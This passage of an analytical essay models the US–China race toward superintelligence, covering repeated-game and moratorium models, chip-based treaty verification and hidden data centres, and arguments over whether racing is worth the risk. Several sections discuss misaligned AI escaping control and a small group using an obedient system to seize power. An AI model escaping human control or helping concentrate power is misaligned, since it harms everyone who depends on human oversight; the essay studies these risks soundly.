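Restraint is easier to sustain here than in the LessWrong essay because a careful country still has a 50 per cent chance of the prize. If we use the essay's payoffs but let restraint mean careful development, with x = 0.3, a country whose rival is careful should accelerate only if the risk is below about 4 per cent. The threshold was 10 per cent when restraint meant that nobody built the system. The comparison assumes that careful development carries no risk of catastrophe.

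Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation if they don't know which round will be the last and care enough about the future, because each can punish the other later. If they know which round is last, both will betray each other in that round, since neither can be punished afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

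AGI changes this because it ends the game, and a country that accelerates may win before its rival can respond. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" strategy, under which a country stays careful until its rival accelerates and then accelerates for good. If the shared cost is 10 and income before AGI arrives is ignored, staying careful is worth 60. A country that accelerates first gets 66 if AGI arrives that year and 50 if it arrives later, because by then both countries are accelerating. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, accelerating first is worth 51.6 on average. Each country therefore does better by staying careful, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

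Breaking the understanding is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving before the rival reacts. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 per cent a year, a country would have to accelerate unnoticed for ten years, but at 30 per cent a year, three years would be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong author quotes, has this situation in mind when he calls "breakout" too easy for arms control to work. His objection is much stronger when superintelligence is close than when it is decades away.

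Income before AGI arrives can either support restraint or undermine it. Let r be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and let k be how much more a country earns in a round when both are careful than when it accelerates alone. If countries choose once and keep to their choice, joint restraint is stable when

(1 − r)/r × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < k.

With r = 0.9 and a shared cost c of 10, restraint is stable if k is at least about 0.67. But k could easily be negative, because the company with the newest model tends to attract customers and investors. If k is −1, restraint is stable only if c is above 25. Without that interim income, the threshold would be 16.

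In the model, the two countries are identical and have the same information, and c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the danger were greater when both accelerated, c would no longer cancel, and a country might hold back even while its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list other complications, such as small accidents that provoke a public backlash and slow the country that was accelerating.

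Repeating the game does not always help rivals cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. In a single round, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated rounds make the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds existential risk that accumulates over time.

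### Four cases for a moratorium

In their preprint, Roussel and colleagues value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C. W is therefore the winner's advantage over the loser when no catastrophe occurs, whereas the prize G is measured against nobody building the system. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused.

A country's chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and on σ, which measures how much luck there is in the race. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one country always wins. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 if σ is 0.1.

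Let P be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C > (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

If two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time and expects about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above 1.59. A joint pause is therefore stable if a catastrophe is more than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. A country that pauses alone wins only 18 per cent of the time, so pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above 8.86.

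If one country has a capability lead of 0.2, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. If C is above 1.35, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should join in only if C is above 3.56. The table shows the resulting equilibria, with the names Roussel and colleagues give them.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal rivals | Capability gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
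| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 2 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

When C is 2, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a leader that has paused. The leader still does better to pause, because it will probably win anyway and pausing makes its own system safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.

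When C is 5, the unequal rivals need less trust than the equal ones. The laggard knows that the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, so it does best to pause too. Each of two equal rivals would pause only if it expected the other to.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for equal rivals from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More luck also makes pausing easier. Doubling σ to 0.2, with W at 1, lowers the original thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16.

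But "moratorium" is a misleading name for the joint pause in this model, because when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins. That could describe a temporary halt in which both finish their safety work before continuing, but not a lasting ban. If nobody built superintelligence, and each country valued that outcome no more than a safe loss, the threshold for a stable joint halt would be 5.67 instead of 1.59. This is the same as the lone actor's threshold, since a 15 per cent risk is worth taking only if the loss is less than 5.67 times the prize.

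Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad and that each chooses only once. They expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium rational in fewer cases.

### What a stag hunt still requires

For both governments to stop, both have to believe that the risk is high. With the payoffs from the LessWrong essay, a government that puts p at 5 per cent will race whatever its rival does. If the rival puts p at 20 per cent but knows that the first government will race, it will race too.

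Even if both rivals put the risk at 20 per cent, each may misjudge the other's estimate. Suppose each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other puts the risk at only 5 per cent. Because 60 per cent is above the limit of 56 per cent, both race, though each would have stopped if it had known the other's estimate.

Governments cannot easily settle this by sharing their estimates of the danger. A country that is behind would like the leader to be scared into slowing down, so it has a reason to call the danger grave even if it does not believe this. A promise to halt is also weak evidence, because a country planning to race in secret would make the same promise. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres is more convincing, because it would hurt a country that planned to cheat.

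The LessWrong author argues that rivals in a stag hunt would not strictly need to enforce a treaty once each was sure of the other, and that the hard part is "verification and assurance". At a risk of 20 per cent, verification only has to bring the suspected chance of cheating below 56 per cent. At 5 per cent, where the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, cheats caught by inspectors must also face a penalty, like the bakers' fines for Sunday trading. If discovery ended a secret project and brought sanctions as bad as losing the race, a one-in-three chance of discovery would deter cheating.

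How much doubt about a rival's compliance a government will accept is partly a political decision. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered three. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not technical findings. The treaty the governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

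### The state of verification in 2026

Most proposals for checking a halt focus on AI chips, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make. A detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI systems, track chips to check compliance and restrict dangerous research. Current applications would remain available.

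Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory. They divide verification into three tasks: watching the chips countries have declared, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding any that countries have hidden.

They consider the first two feasible. Inspectors could watch declared data centres with cameras and power meters, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. As a last resort, they could switch a site off. New chips are easy to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips, and only three companies supply their fast memory.

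Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which relied on public sources, located only about 15 per cent of the chips.

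How easily satellites can find a data centre depends on its cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. When Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and none below.

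These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their detection limit comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether a hidden site of this size could break a treaty depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, but training uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, ten thousand hidden H100s could exceed the limit in about three days. Two of the other proposals set their ban at 10^27 calculations, which the same site would take about eight years to reach. A stricter limit leaves a wider safety margin against dangerous systems but is much easier to break in secret.

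Much of the technology for watching declared chips is still in development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, finds that the devices most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips and remote off-switches, still need basic research and development. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported laboratory measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including while training was hidden among user requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a design, so far only schematic, for a gateway that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips.

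Verification could progress fairly quickly if governments funded it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines simple monitoring devices with a data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test private records without revealing them. The records need to stay private because neither government wants the other's inspectors to learn its best methods.

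Export controls could serve as a trial for treaty verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. This would help the United States find smuggled chips now, and governments could later use it for a treaty. But it only detects violations, so someone would still have to act on them.

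Governments are currently discussing much less than this. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US–China dialogue on superintelligence covers testing practices and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither would show whether a country had halted. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

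### Secret projects and additional rivals

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as researchers find ways to do more with fewer chips. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some research, which is harder to monitor than chips. Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who defends the self-interest argument) found that about half of the new methods behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, could have been developed with fewer than eight H100 chips. There is no known way to reliably find every cluster that small.

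*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) assesses 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best means of finding them. American financial regulators, who have paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, provide a model for rewarding whistleblowers. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group.

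Laws would also reduce the number of people willing to take part. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A government running its own secret project could protect its staff from prosecution.

Rivals have reason to agree early, while AI research still needs human experts, because a secret project would have employees who might reveal it. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project may need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher remains unsure how well countries could verify limits on research.

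A government that puts the risk at 20 per cent and trusts its rival to halt has nothing to gain from a secret project, because racing alone is worth −1 with the payoffs in the LessWrong essay. The models suggest that a secret project would come from a government that thinks the risk is lower, or from one that suspects its rival of cheating and wants insurance. If the rival discovers the project, it will see it as proof of bad faith.

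A secret project would usually be slower than an open one because it would have fewer chips and people. In the RAND model, this would reduce how much cheating improves a country's chance of coming first. But a slow project can still win if everyone else has stopped completely, and a long halt gives it more time.

A third rival makes trust harder because each country has to rely on two others. In the game with a 20 per cent risk, a country facing one rival should halt if it thinks the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to halt. If a third country joins on the same terms, each country has to think the other two are each at least 65 per cent likely to halt, assuming the two choose independently. At a risk of 12 per cent, adding the third country raises the required likelihood from 81 to 90 per cent.

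Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more actors will be able to break an agreement as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls. If one of them is certain to go ahead and nobody can stop it, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects everyone else's decision, just as when a single rival races.

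## Whether winning is worth the danger to the winner

In the models, a country's best choice depends on how much it values winning, how much it fears losing and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. People who want their country to race believe that the winner would dominate the world and that a rival's victory would be a disaster in itself. Critics reply that a technology this powerful would also endanger whoever got it first.

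### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival" is at stake in the race with China. The same year, Dario Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

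*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon; it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination; a rival with that advantage would threaten the nation's security and prosperity; and some rival is already racing, or probably will.

Advocates add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so people go without those benefits for every year it is delayed. Many also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research to produce still better systems, and a lead of a few months could become enormous.

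Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether rapid progress toward AGI is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster progress would shorten this period, and AGI might help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

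But Kreps assumes that governments can track each other's progress from published test results and the scale of computing. She concedes that a state that is open about its progress could lose out to a rival that hides its own, and a race for world domination gives both sides a strong reason to hide. Miles Brundage, who sees speed as the danger because competitors cut corners, also expects much less time to prepare than Kreps does. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

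Amodei has since called for the industry to slow down, but he still thinks slowing too much is dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports that he told CNN in September 2026 that "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" if progress is too slow. This is a stronger argument than a simple wish to win, because it compares racing with a rival's victory rather than with a world in which nobody builds AGI.

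### Dangers that would remain if alignment succeeded

Many advocates of racing accept that AGI could escape control, but expect researchers to solve that problem in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that misaligned AI is only one of at least five ways AGI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. A small group could use an obedient system to seize power. A country that feared domination could start a war to prevent it. Repeated disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapsed, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost real control.

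They do not put numbers on these dangers. If each had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the combined risk would be about 14 per cent. In practice, reducing some of these dangers may increase others, since a system that reliably obeys is less likely to escape but easier to misuse.

Who suffers also matters to a self-interested country. War or loss of control would probably harm the winner too. But if the winner used an obedient system to dominate everyone else, most of the harm would fall on other countries, and a selfish government could leave that harm out of D.

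Nuclear war is the danger they examine most closely. AI could help a country find its enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or disable the enemy's command systems with swarms of autonomous weapons. It could also speed up military decisions, leaving little time to check whether an alarm is false. In Ellsberg's terms, each of these developments would make waiting riskier.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could make a first strike safe. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks, and an attacker cannot practice the strike under real conditions. If he is right, nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. But winning would also be worth less, because a country that still did not dare to attack a nuclear power would not have a decisive advantage.

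Leaders may not see it that way. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a government may attack because it believes its rival is close to a disarming weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. A false belief in AGI's military power could therefore lead one country to race for an advantage that does not exist and another to go to war to stop the first.

The best reply in favor of racing is that most of these dangers remain if the rival builds AGI, so they count against racing only to the extent that racing makes them worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this, but argue that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

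### Whether faster progress helps safety research

Racers can also argue that slowing down would not help much with alignment, because researchers need powerful systems to study, and those systems may eventually do much of the research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to control. Tests can show when the next system would exceed that range, but they help only if the developer can then stop. A race makes stopping harder, which makes the tests less useful.

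Speed also reduces the time available at each stage. If researchers would normally have two years with systems of a given ability, doubling the pace brings better systems sooner but leaves only one year with each generation. Some precautions, such as new laws or an agreement between the United States and China, also take time that better AI can't easily shorten.

A racer can reply that a country far enough ahead could stop and use its lead to work on safety. This would work if the lead was large and the leader was willing to stop. A country could pause for a year of testing and still be ahead if its lead was two years, but not if it was two months.

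### Whether the first AGI would bring dominance

Being first may not be enough to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast the leader can make them.

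A large lead would also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects against the best-equipped foreign intelligence services, and they put AI companies at level two or three. A rival could steal the leading model or train its own on that model's answers. If that failed, it could sabotage the leader's data centres.

The best argument for racing is that an intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a large one before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid change, and a country that has lost control of its AI system cannot use it to dominate others.

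If the winner would not dominate, losing is less frightening too. The winner would be richer and better armed for a time, but the loser could catch up or join with others against it. A racer could still want that temporary lead, but it is much harder to justify risking extinction for it.

### Whether restraint would be better than racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries. The columns show a country's payoffs after each change.

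| | Racers' view | Higher risks | Smaller benefits | Value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| You race, rival halts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| You halt, rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game begins as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a stag hunt. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. In the third column, racing is as good as halting if the rival halts and better if the rival races, so a country would have no reason to halt until the final step, in which cooperation makes a joint halt more valuable.

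The table makes their case look weaker than it is. They lower the payoff when both countries race because racing is dangerous, but a country that races alone runs many of the same risks. If those risks reduced its payoff in the third column from 3 to 2, each country would already prefer to halt if its rival did. They also leave the payoff for halting alone at 0, although their doubts about dominance imply that losing would be less bad.

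With the final payoffs, a country should halt if it puts the chance of its rival racing below two thirds. It should accept a higher chance if halting would make the rival less likely to race. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to race when the country races, racing is worth 1.2, and halting is better if it would bring the rival's chance of racing below 76 per cent. Even with the racers' original payoffs, halting is better if it would bring that chance below about 27 per cent. That condition is demanding, and it assumes that the rival can see the halt and respond.

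Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This could buy time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers work without huge data centres that others can attack. If projects became secure against hacking, missiles would be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore remain undecided about deterrence.

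They are more confident about cooperation, which could start with joint safety research and agreed tests long before a halt. Sanctions could punish a country that broke an agreement.

The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that China might sign an agreement and then cheat, so the benefits of cooperation would never arrive. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was even under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries and companies were publishing many of their models. Someone who thinks China is already committed to racing can accept nearly everything they say about the dangers and still reject their conclusion.

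### How a decisive weapon endangers its owner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the racers' own strongest assumptions. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

If that is true, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has a reason to stop it by force. Good security makes this problem worse, because if Chinese spies cannot erase the American lead by stealing the system, China may have no option left except an attack.

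The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would not need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, in which the United States had no time to spare for safety.

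Racers can reply that bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be suicidal. Katzke and Futerman think China might still risk a limited attack, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles. If China thought American domination was at least as bad as nuclear war, and was sure an attack would stop the project, it should attack whenever it thought nuclear escalation was less likely than an American victory in the race. Rendall and colleagues' doubt about going to war over harmless-looking research does not apply here, because Katzke and Futerman assume that China knows what the research could produce.

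Under the same assumption, losing control of AI is also more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own country if it escaped, so a larger military prize, G, brings a larger loss, D. If both double, the highest risk worth taking stays the same. But Katzke and Futerman think the actual risk, p, would rise. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so quickly that rivals could not keep up, and safety researchers might not either.

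Katzke and Futerman think a country is unlikely to pull ahead slowly enough to stay in control, because rivals would see it happening and could copy the technology or intervene.

They also warn that winning could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. A race makes this more likely because it requires haste and secrecy. Supporters of racing can reply that a weakened American democracy would still be better for Americans than Chinese domination. That may be true, but winning is worth much less if it weakens American democracy.

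Katzke and Futerman admit that fear for its own survival can lead a state to risk everyone's. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It goes ahead because it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction.

The result depends heavily on that last judgement. Suppose the United States thought domination only 40 per cent as bad as extinction, and a Chinese system also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping. The expected loss from holding back would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.092 of an extinction, compared with 0.1 from going ahead. Leaving aside any benefit from winning, the United States should hold back. With the original values, it should also hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of China building the system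 to below 10 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps the last two figures, but their explanation makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough. But this result depends on the payoff of 10, which they chose as an illustration.

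Their argument is strongest against people who expect complete dominance. Much of it doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to bring only a large advantage, but that person also has less reason to fear coming second.

### What experts and company leaders say about the risk

The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites shows how much the wording of a question matters. In 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal answered it, about 15 per cent of those invited. Those asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5 per cent. Another group, asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more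 likely than all the ways together.

A 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower figures for a narrower outcome. AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38 per cent. If D = 99G, a lone actor should refuse the risk at the experts' estimate but accept it at the superforecasters'.

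Some individual estimates from 2026 are higher. Geoffrey Hinton said a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). People who are especially worried have more reason to speak out.

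Amodei no longer likes to give a single number. In January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he objected that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper*. He thinks the risk is very low if the industry and governments act well, and much higher if they do not.

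In the models, p is the risk from building the system, while most published estimates also allow for the chance that people will slow down. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10 per cent, and thinks there is an even chance of a slowdown that would reduce it to 2 per cent. The risk from racing must then be 18 per cent. A government that used the 10 per cent figure to decide whether to race would greatly underestimate the risk.

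Public statements may not match private beliefs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Others suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem more powerful.

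People who sincerely fear the danger may still accept it because they hope for great benefits or distrust a less careful rival. Money also discourages caution. In his January essay, Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

### What Trump and Xi say about losing control

President Trump describes the prize as huge and the danger as manageable. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he told a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that superintelligence, his name for AI in general, was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also promised to block any "globalist regulation" that would hold it back. His policy fits his stated beliefs, since someone who puts p close to zero has little reason to slow down.

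Xi Jinping speaks more about control. At the White House in September he urged safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". But Xi has also encouraged countries to use open-source AI, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. His statements don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or what he would give up to prevent one.

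According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The agreement covers decisions that people delegate to AI and can take back, such as when a general lets an obedient system choose targets. It doesn't address the danger of permanently losing control of a superintelligence. Neither president has publicly accepted a limit on how capable AI may become.

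### When a leader's interest differs from the country's

Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger to the country, but the person who ends up with the power may see it as a benefit. Suppose citizens value a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −9, so they would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 10 per cent. Suppose also that a safe win has a one-in-four chance of turning their president into a dictator, an outcome they value at −1. Their expected gain from a safe win falls to 0.5, and the highest risk they should accept falls to about 5 per cent. If the president agrees with them about everything else but values being a dictator at 3, his expected gain rises to 1.5 and he should accept a risk of up to about 14 per cent.

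Ambition can also make a ruler more careful if he already has nearly complete power. He has less to gain from a system that could increase his power, and he may fear that the engineers who run it will overthrow him. A ruler like Xi could therefore have a stronger personal reason for caution than an ambitious outsider.

Many company leaders hold their positions only as long as investors and boards support them. The head of a company may think a pause would be good for everyone, including herself, but expect to lose her job if she starts one alone. Her replacement might then resume the work, in which case she would have given up her career without making anyone safer.

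Leaders with short terms are tempted to leave dangers to their successors, as in the earlier example of the four-year politician. Short terms also make treaties harder. A president who accepts limits on AI suffers politically at once, while much of the benefit comes later, and the other side can't be sure the next president will keep the agreement. But a president near the end of his time in office may want a treaty as his legacy.

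Xi has no term limit, so he may expect to live with the results of his decisions for longer. But he turned 73 in June 2026, the same month Trump turned 80, and age can give a leader a reason to hurry. If AI medicine would add 20 years to everyone's life, a leader with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a citizen with 40 years left. If safety work would delay the medicine by 15 years, the leader would probably die before it arrived, while the citizen could wait.

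Some leaders think about living longer. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and whether people might live to 150 this century. There is no evidence that such hopes have influenced either man's AI policy. An old leader may also care about his children or how history will remember him, and either would give him a reason to protect a future he will not live to see.

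## What a halt in one country achieves while others continue

A government that feared superintelligence could order every company in its territory to stop working on it, but it could not stop work elsewhere. Critics of a halt by one country say that country would give up the technology and still face the danger, because a rival would build the same system. The strength of this objection depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead, how dangerous its system would be and how soon it could finish.

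### How competition between countries weakens restraint

Strict rules can send work abroad. A company barred from training a system in one country can start the project in another, investors can back a foreign competitor, and researchers can take jobs overseas. In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. A national halt would also put experienced researchers out of work, making them easier for foreign companies to hire.

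But the most advanced AI work is hard to move, because it needs huge data centres and also needs chips whose export the United States controls. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wanted them built at home, but a government with that power could also use it to stop companies from moving abroad to escape a halt.

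Enforcement would have gaps. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, recounts a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. The US Commerce Department has restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

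Governments also fear falling behind militarily, which worries them more than losing an industry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. According to TechRadar, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. This fear makes coming second look worse, so a government needs more trust in its rival before it will stop. But a country could halt work on superintelligence and still give its armed forces the AI that already exists.

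### How much of the risk a rival would replace

Suppose the first country to build a superintelligence shuts out everyone else, so only its system can cause a catastrophe. If the country in the lead halts, the risk it removes is

own risk − (rival's risk × chance that the rival goes ahead anyway).

| Own risk | Rival's risk | Chance that the rival goes ahead | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 1 percentage point |
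| 10% | 10% | 30% | 7 percentage points |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 4 percentage points |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | −8 percentage points |

In the last row, halting makes a catastrophe more likely, because a less careful rival will almost certainly take over. Developers have this situation in mind when they say they must stay ahead to keep everyone safe.

The formula uses the chance that the rival goes ahead after the leader has stopped. This may be much lower than the chance that the rival is racing now, since the rival may be racing only because it fears the leader.

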